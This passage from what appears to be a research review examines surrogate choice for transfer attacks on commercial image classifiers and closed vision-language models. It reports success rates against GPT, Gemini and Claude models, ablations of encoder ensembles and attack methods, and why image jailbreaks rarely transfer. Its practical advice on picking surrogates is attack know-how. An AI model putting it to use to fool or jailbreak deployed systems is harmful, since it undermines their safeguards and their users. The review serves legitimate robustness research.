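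Pretraining the surrogate raised the matching rate on objects by 2.0 percentage points but lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8. Mao and colleagues reason that a pretrained surrogate should be more like the target and so should do better on both measures, and they conclude that "model similarity" is not a well-defined concept. The conclusion is sound if similarity means similar accuracy. It is a weaker objection to gradient alignment, which is defined for a particular loss. A surrogate's gradient can align well with the target's when the attack aims for a specific label, such as "baseball", and still align poorly when the attack aims for any wrong label.

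### Single-step attacks and the size of the perturbation

Su and colleagues had found that an attack taking one large step along the gradient transfers better than one taking many small steps, even though the iterative attack is much stronger on the surrogate. The same was true on the commercial services. For objects, the single-step attack's misclassification rate was 7.3 percentage points above the baseline attack's, while the iterative attack's was 0.3 points above it. Attacks designed to find the smallest perturbation were about 5 points below the baseline. The single-step and iterative attacks did equally well at making the services repeat the surrogate's error, so the single-step attack's advantage was in causing errors of any kind.

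The explanation may be the L2 norm of the perturbation more than gradients. A single-step attack moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, while an iterative one can move many pixels only part of the way, so the single-step attack has a larger L2 norm at the same L-infinity norm. Mao and colleagues reported a correlation above 0.8 between L2 norm and misclassification, compared with at most 0.41 for L-infinity norm. When they removed the overlap between the two norms, the L-infinity correlation became slightly negative. They say their results partly agree with laboratory work that recommended relaxing the L-infinity budget.

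They then tried an attack that doesn't use gradients. They moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, and repeated this until the image fooled the surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts. Google misclassified 39.1% of the resulting images, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and AWS 16.5%. On every service, this is higher than the rate their regression gives for the single-step gradient attack, which is about 31% for Google and 14% for Aliyun.

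Mao and colleagues treat this as evidence that a large L2 norm is a direct source of transferability. It also makes the misclassification rate harder to interpret, because if random noise does as well as a gradient attack, many of the errors may come from the services' difficulty with noisy pictures, and a better surrogate could not add much. That would help explain the surrogate's small contribution in the table above. Sending the services random noise that had never been checked against a surrogate would separate the effect of the noise from that of the surrogate. Matching rates are less open to this objection, because noise alone is not especially likely to produce the surrogate's wrong label.

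The single-step advantage has not survived newer iterative attacks, at least between research models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under common settings, with ResNet-50 as the default surrogate and a budget of 16/255. Averaged over the seven other undefended networks and five defences in their benchmark, untargeted success rates were:

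| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Single-step | 28.7% |
| Plain iterative | 21.7% |
| Iterative with momentum | 33.1% |
| GRA, a recent gradient-based method | 65.4% |

The old ordering still holds for the plain versions, but GRA more than doubles the single-step rate. All four attacks used the same surrogate, so the gap comes entirely from how they used it. This casts doubt on earlier rankings of surrogates, since a network that did poorly under a plain iterative attack might do well under a better one. Wang and colleagues also found that some published attacks fail to beat established baselines under the same settings. Their benchmark includes no closed services, so it doesn't test whether Google or AWS would be equally vulnerable to the newer attacks.

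### Architecture and confidence

Mao and colleagues found no dominant architecture among VGG-16, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 in attacks on the commercial services, and they say this contradicts Su and colleagues' finding on VGG. Only 18 of the 180 settings used VGG or Inception, so the comparison is weak evidence.

In a separate experiment, they attacked the object task with pretrained VGG surrogates of four depths. Averaged over services and attacks, their regression coefficients imply a misclassification rate of about 22% for VGG-16, 14% for the other three depths and 13% for comparable pretrained ResNets. The ResNet figure comes from a different regression, so the comparison is rough. VGG-16 still looks like a good surrogate here, but VGG-19, which did just as well in Su and colleagues' study, looks ordinary, so choosing just any VGG model would not have reliably helped an attacker.

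The laboratory advice about confidence held up less well. Some attacks can continue until the surrogate's raw score for the wrong class leads by a chosen margin. Su and colleagues had found that a larger margin slightly improves transfer, but Mao and colleagues found that it had no reliable effect on the services. The margin between the surrogate's *probabilities* for the two classes predicted success much better. The raw margin has the same scale problem as $S$.

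### What "complexity" means for a surrogate

Mao and colleagues challenge the classical theory most directly. They found that a medium-sized surrogate worked better than both simpler and deeper ones, and they describe this result as inconsistent with Demontis and colleagues' finding that simpler surrogates were better.

The evidence is more mixed than that summary suggests. For object recognition on the services, ResNet surrogates with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well. For gender, the 50-layer surrogate was about 2 percentage points worse than the 18-layer one, the same direction as in classical classifiers. The non-monotonic pattern comes from two other experiments. In one, ResNet-34 beat both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but the target was a VGG-16 network on the researchers' own machines. The other compared four VGG surrogates on the services. VGG-16 caused 7.8 percentage points more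 misclassification than VGG-11, and the other two depths matched VGG-11. Apparently only one network was trained at each depth, so a lucky training run could produce a single peak like that.

Mao and colleagues also use "complexity" differently. They count layers and parameters, whereas Demontis and colleagues varied regularization and tied complexity to gradient size and loss variability. Adding layers to a ResNet does not necessarily make its loss more variable.

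Layer count and parameter count can give different rankings of model complexity. In Su and colleagues' collection of 18 models, VGG-19 is the most complex by parameter count, with 144 million, but one of the simplest by layer count, with 19. A 152-layer ResNet in the same collection has 61 million parameters.

Mao and colleagues made the substitution because they considered loss variability too computationally demanding to measure for networks of this size. They also argue that real attackers choose between depths, and that very simple surrogates can't do the task at all. The two-layer network that was Demontis and colleagues' most complex surrogate reached only about 15% accuracy on the ten object classes, where guessing would give 10%. This limits the advice to choose simple surrogates, because Demontis and colleagues compared simple and complex versions of similar accuracy, which is hard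 to achieve when the simpler version has fewer layers.

The contradiction is therefore partial. Mao and colleagues showed that depth is a poor guide for choosing a surrogate, and they call this result "a complement" to the earlier work. They did not test whether smoother surrogates of a fixed architecture do better against closed services. Their closest test used adversarial training at a single strength, which raised object misclassification by about 1 percentage point and lowered the gender error rates by about 2. This is weak evidence because Springer and colleagues found that adversarial training can help or hurt depending on its strength.

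Zhang and colleagues tested attacks built on surrogates with controlled smoothness against three commercial services and report that they worked there too. However, they designed those surrogates to improve alignment as well, so this success does not show that smoothness was responsible.

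## Which surrogates work for adversarial images against closed vision-language models

An attacker can target a specific wrong label on a commercial recognition service, but a vision-language model returns a sentence, and there is no list of possible sentences to choose from. Most successful attackers have instead used a second picture as the target. For example, they alter a photograph of a harbour until open models represent it similarly to a photograph of a cake. Then they ask the closed model to describe the altered photograph and check whether the description is about cake.

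### Matching a second picture

A vision encoder gives similar feature vectors, or embeddings, to pictures with similar content. Write $f_1, \dots, f_T$ for the encoders that serve as surrogates, $x$ for the source image and $x_{\text{goal}}$ for the picture that the attacker wants described. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x_{\text{goal}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

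This is the classical iterative attack with a different loss, and papers on these attacks usually use a budget of 16/255. Outsiders can't measure how well a surrogate's gradients align with those of the closed model's encoder, so success rates are the only direct evidence of which surrogates work.

Researchers usually measure success by having the closed model describe both the altered image and the target image. A second language model rates how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the rating reaches a threshold. These attacks only change the model's description of an image. Image jailbreaks, which have to change whether a model answers a harmful request, are a separate and harder problem.

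### Why attackers use CLIP encoders

OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on captioned images, so its embeddings cover almost anything people write captions about, whereas an ImageNet classifier covers only a thousand labels. Developers of open vision-language models often build on a CLIP encoder or a close relative, and attackers hope that developers of closed models do something similar. Attacking CLIP also takes little compute, because the gradient passes only through the encoder, not through a language model with billions of parameters. Dozens of variants are free to download, which makes ensembles easy to build.

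None of this proves that CLIP encoders are the best surrogates, but some evidence suggests that ordinary ImageNet classifiers are poor ones. Springer and colleagues crafted images on an ImageNet classifier, and only 0.4% of them fooled CLIP. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used ImageNet classifiers as surrogates against three open vision-language models and found all three highly robust when the ensemble was small. They switched to CLIP surrogates for commercial models.

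### Victims with the same encoder and victims with another

If closed models are vulnerable because their encoders resemble CLIP, attacks should work better on a victim that uses the surrogate's own encoder. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a set of attacks on open models, whose encoders are publicly known. Their default surrogate was CLIP-L/14, a large CLIP encoder that divides an image into patches 14 pixels wide. One victim, LLaVA-1.5, uses the same type of encoder, while two others, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, use encoders that their own developers trained.

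These untargeted attacks pushed an image's embedding away from its starting point, within a budget of 8/255. A vision-language model judged whether the resulting caption counted as a success. The table gives success rates on 1,000 photographs. GDA is Zhang and colleagues' own method, and the other rows are earlier attacks they re-ran.

| Attack | Surrogate | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
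| Schlarmann and Hein | The whole of BLIP-2 | 28.4% | 26.8% | 23.0% |
| Attack-Bard | CLIP-L/14 | 38.4% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| Cui and colleagues | CLIP-L/14 | 41.8% | 24.2% | 24.6% |
| VT-Attack | CLIP-L/14 | 46.0% | 31.4% | 31.6% |
| GDA | CLIP-L/14 | 55.4% | 39.0% | 41.2% |

The four attacks crafted on CLIP-L/14 succeeded on LLaVA 13 to 18 percentage points more often than on the other two victims. The first row is evidence that this isn't simply because LLaVA is easier to fool. Schlarmann and Hein's attack, which uses a different vision-language model, BLIP-2, as its surrogate, succeeded only 2 to 5 points more often on LLaVA than on the others. It did slightly better than Cui and colleagues' attack on Qwen2.5-VL, but 13 points worse on LLaVA.

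Overall, sharing an encoder seems to help by around 15 points in this setting, but not for every attack. Zhang and colleagues also adapted three attacks from image classification, and two of these had little or no advantage on LLaVA. Those two were also the weakest attacks in the comparison, so they had less effect to lose in transfer.

Attacks can transfer without a shared encoder, since GDA still succeeded about 40% of the time without one. Sharing an encoder doesn't guarantee success either, since GDA failed on almost half the images given to LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting transfer into two steps. The perturbation first has to change the output of the victim's encoder, and that change then has to alter the caption the language model writes. The second step can fail even when the two encoders are the same.

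Knowing which image patches matter most to CLIP-L/14 tells an attacker almost nothing about which ones LLaVA relies on. The top 20% of patches for each model had an overlap (shared patches divided by all patches selected by either) of 0.112, about the same as the 0.111 expected from two random selections of that size. The patches that CLIP associates with the words of a caption overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 0.223, so GDA concentrates its perturbation on those patches.

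Part of GDA's lead may come from how it applies the perturbation budget. It treats 8/255 as an average over the image rather than a cap on every pixel, and allows larger changes where the caption map is strong. This doesn't affect the comparison between victim models, because each row uses the same attack throughout.

### What this implies for undisclosed encoders

Zhang and colleagues report that direct transfer worked less well on commercial models, and they attribute this to a larger gap between surrogate and victim. They therefore crafted images on three CLIP encoders at once and applied random resizing and similar changes during optimization. With both measures, GDA succeeded on 80.0% of images against GPT-4o, 66.8% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% against GPT-5.4.

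These rates don't show that GPT-4o contains a CLIP encoder, even though they are higher than the 55.4% on LLaVA. The attack on the commercial models was stronger than the one on LLaVA, and images crafted on CLIP can also fool Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which use other encoders. Encoders trained separately on large collections of web images may learn much the same features. A high success rate could therefore come from a CLIP encoder or from another encoder with similar features, and a low one could come from a different encoder, from preprocessing or from the language model.

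An outsider can reasonably infer that CLIP encoders are similar enough to whatever the companies behind closed models use for attacks to transfer often. If a company uses a public CLIP encoder unchanged, the open-model results suggest that an attacker would do noticeably better with that exact encoder than with a different one. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder the company uses can hedge by using several.

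### The claimed scaling law for surrogates

Liu and colleagues tried to work out how much each extra surrogate is worth. They collected 64 ImageNet classifiers and crafted images on random subsets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. They then tested the images on seven classifiers with other architectures. The attacks were targeted, with a budget of 8/255, 100 source images and five goal classes: cat, car, ship, deer and bird. The success rate followed

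$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C,$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates. The slope $\alpha$ depended on the architecture of the model under attack, and $C$ on that model, the goal class and the attack settings. Under this law every doubling adds the same amount. If a doubling is worth 5 percentage points, going from 1 surrogate to 64 adds 30 points, and the next 5 points take another 64 surrogates.

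The theoretical argument treats each surrogate as an independent random draw from the population of all image models. The ideal adversarial image has the lowest average loss over the whole population, and the attacker approximates it with the image that has the lowest average loss over $T$ draws. If the approximation converges at all, its distance from the ideal image shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ and its excess loss in proportion to $1/T$.

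This argument doesn't establish the logarithmic law. An excess loss that shrinks like $1/T$ levels off, while $\log T$ keeps growing, and nothing in the argument connects the loss to the success rate. The predicted excess loss is also far larger than the losses measured. For the loss function used in the experiments, it is about $D/2T$, where $D$ is the number of values in the image. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with 64 surrogates the formula gives nearly 1,200, but the measured losses were roughly between 0 and 10. The theorem could apply only to a far larger ensemble. Liu and colleagues say that their surrogates are not independent draws and that the theorems are not directly related to the measurements. The law is best read as a curve that fits the results well for 1 to 64 classifiers.

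Even within that range, the results depend on the kind of attack. With a standard momentum method, the surrogates' gradients pointed in such different directions that their average shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew. The success rate still rose, but it stayed lower than with attacks designed to find directions that the surrogates share. This is to be expected, given the low gradient alignment between ordinary deep networks.

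The number of surrogates is also confounded with their quality, because a large random subset is more likely than a small one to include the surrogate that best suits the target. Liu and colleagues note that success rates varied widely between small ensembles depending on which models they contained, so an attacker who could pick the right few might not need many.

The attacks on commercial models used up to 12 CLIP encoders, which is between three and four doublings from a single encoder. The success rate again rose with the number of encoders. The headline result of over 90% on GPT-4o was measured separately, with the full ensemble. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, GPT-4o's description mentioned the goal class for 99% of images when the goal was a cat, 97% for birds, 91% for ships, 89% for deer and 52% for cars. The average is about 86%, so "over 90%" holds for three of the five classes.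 At 8/255, the average was about 47%. The surrogates were the same for every class, so the 47-point gap between cats and cars comes entirely from the choice of goal.

### M-Attack and what each encoder contributed

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, March 2025) showed that three encoders could be enough. Its method, M-Attack, uses three CLIP variants. Two of them, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, are similar in size but use patches 32 and 16 pixels wide. The third is much larger, uses 14-pixel patches and was trained on the public LAION collection. At each step, M-Attack compares a random crop of the altered image with the goal image.

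On 100 images with a budget of 16/255, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. It succeeded 78% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Success rates on the versions of Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 that reason before answering were within 3 points of those on the ordinary versions. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning made little difference because it happens in text and the paired models share their vision components. All of these models have since been superseded.

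The most useful experiment on surrogates dropped each encoder in turn. The table gives attack success rates on 100 images. With all three encoders, the success rate against Claude is slightly lower than the headline figure because the step size was different.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
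| Without ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without the LAION encoder | 66% | 39% | 17% |

The LAION encoder matters most against GPT-4o and Gemini, while ViT-B/32 matters most against Claude. Leaving out ViT-B/32 barely reduces success against the other two. With 100 images, differences of a few points could easily be chance, but a fall from 26% to 3% or from 78% to 39% is too large for that. Replacing one of the CLIP encoders with BLIP-2 also helped against GPT-4o and Gemini and hurt against Claude. Li and colleagues conclude that no single selection is best for every target.

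The paper attributes the difference to patch size. Small patches capture detail and large ones capture overall structure, and the paper suggests that Claude may respond more to structure. But the three encoders also differ in size and training data, so patch size is only one possible explanation.

The result offers little support for the classical preference for simple surrogates, because the encoder that mattered most against two of the three targets was by far the largest. But it doesn't refute that preference either, since Demontis and colleagues compared models by regularization rather than size, and ViT-B/16 is not a regularized version of the LAION encoder.

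### Jia and colleagues' test on 2026 models

Jia, Qin and colleagues report the broadest of these tests, with five surrogates, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Three are CLIP encoders of the same types as in M-Attack. The fourth is InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model, and the fifth is DINOv2, a Meta encoder trained on images without captions.

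They paired 1,000 source images with 1,000 randomly chosen goal photographs and altered each source image within a perturbation budget of 16/255. They asked every target model to describe the image in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o then rated how similar the target's description of the altered image was to its description of the goal image. A rating of at least 0.5, the point on the scale at which two descriptions share a subject, counted as a success.

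Their own attack, called IAU-FOA, matches the embeddings of whole images, as earlier attacks did, and adds three things:

- It sorts the patches of both images into groups and matches the groups too, so that the altered image picks up details of the goal image as well as its general subject.
- It computes gradients on darkened, brightened and tinted copies of the image, so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel values.
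- It changes the weight of each surrogate during the optimization according to how its match with the goal image is changing.

The six main commercial targets were two models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated the test with only the three strongest attacks on five newer models: three versions of GPT-5.6 (including Sol), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table shows average success rates for the attacks that used the same five surrogates and the same budget.

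| Attack | Six commercial models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| COA | 0.1% | |
| AnyAttack | 0.6% | |
| M-Attack | 34.8% | |
| FOA, the forerunner of IAU-FOA | 39.7% | |
| M-Attack-v2 | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| MPCAttack | 58.9% | 45.2% |
| IAU-FOA | 75.0% | 66.7% |

Rates on individual models ranged from 67% to 82% among the first six. The near-zero rates for COA and AnyAttack serve as a control, showing that the judge rarely passes an image by accident, whether because the two pictures happened to be alike or because noise confused the target. Accidental success was a serious concern with the misclassification rates in Mao and colleagues' study, where random noise did as well as gradient attacks. However, Jia and colleagues ran their competitors' attacks themselves, partly with surrogates those attacks were not designed for, so the near-zero rates may understate what COA and AnyAttack can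 do.

The test also included six open models, two of which, InternVL3-14B and InternVL3-78B, belong to the same family as one of the surrogates. M-Attack succeeded on 66.1% of pairs with the 14B model but only 44.0% with the 78B model, the lowest rate among the open targets. Its success rates on the four open models from other families were between 57% and 68%, so sharing a family with a surrogate evidently did not guarantee a higher success rate. Family membership is also weak evidence of a shared encoder, because the largest InternVL3 models have a much bigger vision encoder than the small ones.

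### Can the 2026 results be compared with 2025?

Jia and colleagues' re-run of M-Attack had a 28.5% success rate on GPT-5.5, compared with the 95% reported for GPT-4o in March 2025. Much of the gap comes from differences in how the two studies measured success rather than from better defences.

| | Original M-Attack study | Re-run in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 |
| Surrogates | Three CLIP encoders | Three CLIP encoders, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 |
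| Budget | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Images | 100 for the headline result | 1,000 |
| Rating needed for success | Above 0.3 | 0.5 or more |
| Request to the target | Not stated | Describe in at most 25 words |

The threshold matters most. On the scale used in both studies, ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 mean "related but not highly similar", so the 2025 study counted descriptions as successes even if they shared only a general theme with the goal image. Li and colleagues also ran M-Attack on 1,000 images and reported results at several thresholds. The success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3 and 61.4% at 0.5. The larger sample and the stricter threshold therefore account for about 34 of the 67 percentage points separating the two studies.

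The remaining 33-point drop, from 61.4% to 28.5%, could reflect a more robust model, but the test setup also changed. The re-run added two surrogates to the ensemble, which may have weakened an attack designed around CLIP. The 25-word limit leaves descriptions less room to mention the goal. Jia and colleagues may also have implemented M-Attack differently.

The same comparison for Anthropic's models shows the opposite trend. M-Attack reached 5.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the 0.5 threshold in 2025 and 53.5% on Claude Opus 4.8 in the re-run. Either these models became easier to fool, or the two added surrogates suit them better, or the change in procedure matters more than it appears to. We can't tell which without running the 2026 procedure on the 2025 models, so comparisons within each study are much more reliable than comparisons between them.

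### Surrogate or method?

Every attack in the table of Jia and colleagues' results used the same surrogates, so the choice of surrogate can't explain the differences in their averages, which range from 0.1% to 75.0%. Even M-Attack and IAU-FOA, which both match image embeddings, differ by 40 points.

Jia and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see where the gain comes from. They used 100 pairs per model, on which the full attack averaged 85.5% rather than 75.0%, so the figures below are comparable only with each other.

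| Version of IAU-FOA | Average success on six commercial models |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 85.5% |
| Equal weight for every surrogate | 80.0% |
| No matching of patch groups | 69.2% |
| No darkened, brightened or tinted copies | 67.5% |

Image augmentation and the finer matching objective each add 16 to 18 points. Without the augmentation, IAU-FOA does about as well as its strongest rival, MPCAttack, which reached 69.0% in another test with 100 pairs per model. The augmented copies could therefore explain most of IAU-FOA's lead. Adjusting the surrogates' weights adds 5.5 points, but random weights also did slightly better than equal ones (81.7%), so some of this gain may be luck, given how few images were tested.

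The augmentation result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that random colour changes were a poor substitute for random crops. Both findings can hold if colour changes help only an attack that already works on parts of the image. Robustness to such changes would also matter against services that process images before the model receives them. When Jia and colleagues recompressed the altered images as JPEGs, IAU-FOA's average fell only from 85.5% to 80.3%, but a filter that blurs fine detail reduced it to 60.5%.

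The IAU-FOA study shows that changing the attack method makes a large difference when the surrogates stay the same. It doesn't show how much the choice of surrogates matters, because it tests no version with a surrogate removed. The best evidence on that is still Li and colleagues' test of 2025 models, in which removing a single encoder lowered the attack's score by up to 29 points on GPT-4o, 39 on Gemini and 23 on Claude.

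The two effects also depend on each other. Li and colleagues tested an older attack that matches whole images and uses a single surrogate. They ran it with each of their three CLIP encoders, and each time it succeeded on 2% of images given to GPT-4o. Ranking surrogates with that attack would therefore have made all three look equally poor. In a related test, matching whole images produced the closest match on the surrogates but the lowest success on the closed models, which suggests that the perturbation had fitted peculiarities of the surrogates that the targets lacked. Better methods also narrowed the gap between open and closed targets in Jia and colleagues' test, from 24 points for M-Attack to 11 for IAU-FOA.

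An attacker choosing surrogates for a closed vision-language model can thus rely on one broad rule, to use several CLIP-type encoders of different kinds. The attacker can't tell from this rule which encoders will matter most, and could not have predicted from public facts about GPT-4o or Claude that ViT-B/32 would matter so much more against Claude.

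## Why image jailbreaks transfer less than images that change a description

An attacker who uses a few CLIP encoders to alter a photo of a harbour has a good chance of making a closed model describe it as a cake. An image jailbreak has to make the model answer an accompanying harmful request instead of refusing. Researchers can quickly craft image jailbreaks on a surrogate model, but these have mostly failed on other models, even ones that share parts with the surrogate.

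### Tests on more than 40 open models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open vision-language models and no closed ones. They built 18 of the models themselves. They mainly used Prismatic, a suite of models that combine a few standard parts in different ways. Each model has a vision encoder, a language model and a connector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can read. This design let them check whether attacks transfer more easily between models that share a particular part.

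They wanted each image to work with many different requests. Using pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, they adjusted the pixels to make the surrogate more likely to give those answers. They reported no perturbation budget. They then tested the image with requests they had held back. Claude 3 Opus rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how harmful and how useful to the attacker it was. They rescaled these ratings to 0–100%, so a score of 87.5% means a rating of 4.5, not that 87.5% of attempts succeeded.

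The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke its surrogate, typically in fewer than 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other model. Sharing a vision encoder or a language model with the surrogate made no difference. For images that change a description, sharing an encoder increased transfer by around 15 percentage points.

Optimizing an image on several models at once didn't make it transfer either. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three ensembles of eight models each. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble, in about as many steps as jailbreaking a single model takes, but failed on every model outside the ensemble. One explanation they offer is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10<sup>104</sup> possible values, while a 512 by 512 colour image has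 about 10<sup>1,900,000</sup>. With so many possible images, the optimizer can find one that exploits the quirks of all eight models without using anything that models in general respond to.

### Transfer between near-copies

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for transfer where it should be easiest, between models that start from the same encoder, language model and connector. The jailbreak images scored about 87.5% on the surrogate.

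| How the target differed from the surrogate | Target's score without the image | Target's score with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Additional training data | About 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes through the training data instead of one | About 30% | About 40% |
| Connector trained alone first, then together with the language model | | No transfer |

The last row is surprising because the surrogate and target differed only in the order in which their parts were trained. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that training the connector alone first is equivalent to starting the joint training from a different connector. They take this as a strong hint that the connector matters for transfer.

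Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues assembled nine of these near-copies, chose one as the target and attacked the other eight together. Transfer was strong, with scores near the maximum, except when the target was the model with the separately trained connector. Transfer was also better with eight surrogates than with two, so ensembles do help when every member closely resembles the target. An outsider attacking a closed frontier model is unlikely to have eight near-copies of it, and could not easily tell in advance which models are close enough, since the researchers have no mathematical definition of "highly similar".

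Niu and colleagues had reported image jailbreaks that transferred between open models. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt the result, partly because Niu and colleagues counted any reply that didn't open with a stock refusal as a success and didn't report how often the targets complied without the image. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of those targets a request from the earlier paper without an image, it produced nearly the same harmful reply.

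### Data-space and representation-space attacks

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, set out to explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer when adversarial images for classifiers and text jailbreaks for language models often succeed. They distinguish attacks on the data a model receives (data-space attacks) from attacks on its internal activations (representation-space attacks). Their argument has five steps:

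1. Models trained on similar data for similar tasks learn similar functions from inputs to outputs.
2. A change to an input that two such models share should therefore affect both in a similar way, so data-space attacks can transfer.
3. Two models can compute similar functions while arranging their internal activations very differently.
4. A change to the activations therefore transfers only if the two arrangements line up, which Gupta and colleagues call geometric alignment.
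5. For a vision-language model built from an encoder, a connector and a language model, text is the shared data. An image acts more like a change to the language model's activations.

Image jailbreaks should therefore fail to transfer between models whose activations are not aligned. Gupta and colleagues prove a simple version of steps 2 and 4 and test both in experiments. Step 5 is an analogy in which they compare the image to an implant in a human brain.

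### The two-network proof

Let $\phi(x)$ be the $H$ activations that a network computes from an input $x$, and let $w$ be a fixed set of weights that turns them into an output:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

A second network represents the same information in different coordinates. Its activations are $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and its weights are $\tilde w = Q^\top w$, for some invertible matrix $Q$. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input.

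A data-space attack replaces $x$ with $x+\delta$. Both networks then output $w \cdot \phi(x+\delta)$, so the attack transfers perfectly. A representation-space attack adds $\delta$ to the activations instead. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$, but the second network gives

$$\tilde w \cdot \big(\tilde\phi(x) + \delta\big) = f(x) + w \cdot (Q\delta).$$

The attack harms both networks equally only if $w \cdot (Q\delta) = w \cdot \delta$. This would hold for every $\delta$ only if $Q^\top$ left $w$ unchanged.

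To see how much harm usually survives, Gupta and colleagues let $Q$ be a random rotation or reflection. Under an L2 budget, the best attack on the first network points along $w$. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is

$$\rho = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|_2^2},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If $Q$ turns $w$ by 60 degrees, half the effect survives. At 90 degrees nothing survives, and beyond that the attack pushes the second network the wrong way, which happens half the time with a random $Q$.

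In many dimensions, a random rotation nearly always leaves $w$ and $Qw$ almost perpendicular. The expected absolute value of $\rho$ is approximately $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, and the chance that it reaches a given level $t$ satisfies

$$\Pr(|\rho| \ge t) \le 2\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)t^2\big).$$

With 4,096 activations, a common number for a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the expected absolute ratio is about 0.012. The probability of a ratio of 0.1 or more is at most about 3 in a billion.

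The expected ratio falls as one over the square root of the dimension. Only the chance of an unusually large ratio falls exponentially, although Gupta and colleagues write that the size of the harm does. Going from 1,024 activations to 4,096 only halves the expected ratio, from 0.025 to 0.012, while the bound on the chance of a ratio of at least 0.1 drops from about 1.2% to 3 in a billion.

The proof is closely related to the classical theory because $\rho$ is the gradient alignment $R$ of Demontis and colleagues, measured at the activations instead of the input. The gradients of the two outputs with respect to the activations are $w$ and $Q^\top w$, and $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them. At the input, the two networks have identical gradients, so $R$ is 1.

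The result depends on the random rotation. Real networks trained on similar data may be aligned better than chance, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ in ways other than a rotation. The setup also guarantees that data-space attacks transfer perfectly, because it makes the two networks compute the same function.

### Experiments on classifiers and soft prompts

In their first experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They looked for a single perturbation that would move 20 images from one class to another, adding it either to the pixels or to the activations at a chosen layer. The pixel perturbations fooled other classifiers almost as often as they fooled the surrogates they were optimized on. The activation perturbations worked on the surrogates but mostly failed on other classifiers, with some transfer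 at the first layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much. Attacking up to seven classifiers at once made no clear difference.

Even the pixel attack's smallest L-infinity budget was 0.25, about eight times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The experiment supports the contrast between pixels and deep activations, but it doesn't show that pixel attacks would transfer as well at ordinary budgets.

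In language models, the counterpart of an activation perturbation is a soft prompt, a set of vectors that the attacker feeds directly into the model in place of words. Gupta and colleagues optimized soft prompts of 80 vectors on each of eight surrogate models and found that the prompts had little effect on other models with the same vector size. They list as a limitation that the optimization was unstable even on the surrogates.

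The same attack did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model (the original and checkpoints from fine-tuning it on three datasets). The activations of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. This fits step 4 of the argument. However, fine-tuned copies also share most of their behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether the attack transferred because of aligned activations or because the models were similar in general.

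### Experiments on vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues next attacked 16 Prismatic models with text. They optimized jailbreak strings on two surrogate models at a time and tested them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% on some targets to 100% on others, and transfer seemed better when the target shared a language model with the surrogates. Image jailbreaks transferred far less on the same suite. But the models received no image in the text test, so it shows only that text jailbreaks can transfer between the language models inside them.

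In their most direct test of the image pathway, Gupta and colleagues skipped the encoder and connector. They took the vectors that a connector produces from an image, optimized noise on those vectors against the language model alone, and inserted the result into other models at the same point. These attacks transferred, so the researchers conclude that the connector is what blocks ordinary image jailbreaks.

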